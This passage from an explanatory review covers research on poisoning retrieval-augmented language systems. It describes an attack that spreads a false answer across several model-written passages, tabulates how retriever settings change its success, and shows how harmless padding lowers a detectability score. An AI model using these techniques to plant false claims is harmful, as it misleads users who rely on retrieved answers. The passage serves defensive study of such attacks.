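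If the effect is real, genuine passages would compete less strongly, because a false passage would start with an advantage over a true one, whereas the calculation above treats them as equal. The effect would shrink as more of the genuine text in a collection becomes machine-written.

### Spreading a claim over several passages

An attacker can also make each passage less suspicious by spreading the false claim across several passages. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) had a language model write five short passages per question. Most of each passage is harmless, and none mentions the correct answer. Each supports the false answer in a different way, for example by treating it as background knowledge or by blurring the distinction between it and the correct answer.

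They tested the attack on 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO in 108 configurations. These varied the retriever (BM25, the dense model BGE or a graph-based method), the number of passages retrieved, the language model, and whether the system searched one database or two. They report regression coefficients, which estimate how much each choice changed a rate on average. The table converts the main ones to percentage points.

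| Change in the system | Poison hit rate | Answer attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving five passages, not two | +14.1 | +7.6 |
| Graph-based retrieval, not BM25 | −6.8 | −6.4 |
| Adding a second, clean copy of the database | – | −8.4 |
| Poisoning the second copy too | +3.5 | +11.0 |

The paper lists only the five largest effects for each measure, so a dash marks an effect it doesn't list. The coefficients don't show how often the attack worked overall, so they can't be compared with the hit rates of other attacks.

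Retrieving more passages usually dilutes a single poison passage, but here it lets the attacker insert several that support each other. Poisoning both databases more than cancelled the benefit of having a second one, leaving the system 2.6 points worse than with a single poisoned database (11.0 − 8.4). Dense retrieval generally did better than BM25, but its advantage shrank on MS MARCO when the system retrieved five passages.

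The evidence that the passages are hard to detect is weak. Pereira and colleagues invented their own visibility score, which gives most of its points to sentences that state the false claim outright. It then combines the share of poisoned sentences, the average sentence score and the highest one:

Δ = 0.45 · (% of sentences poisoned) + 0.35 · average + 0.20 · maximum

If the last sentence of a five-sentence passage scores 80 points and the others score 0, Δ is 9 + 5.6 + 16 = 30.6, and the passage counts as suspicious. Adding five more harmless sentences at the start lowers Δ to 23.3, and the passage counts as normal, although the claim hasn't changed. By construction, an attack that keeps its false content short will do well on this score. No existing filter was run on the passages.

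The poison hit rate is also a poor measure of this kind of attack, since one passage in the top-k counts as a hit even if its claim is too weak to change an answer alone. Poison recall would be more informative. Rules that compare passages with each other are the natural defense, but the poison passages argue for the claim in different ways, and nobody has tested whether they still form a cluster tight enough for GuardRAG to delete.
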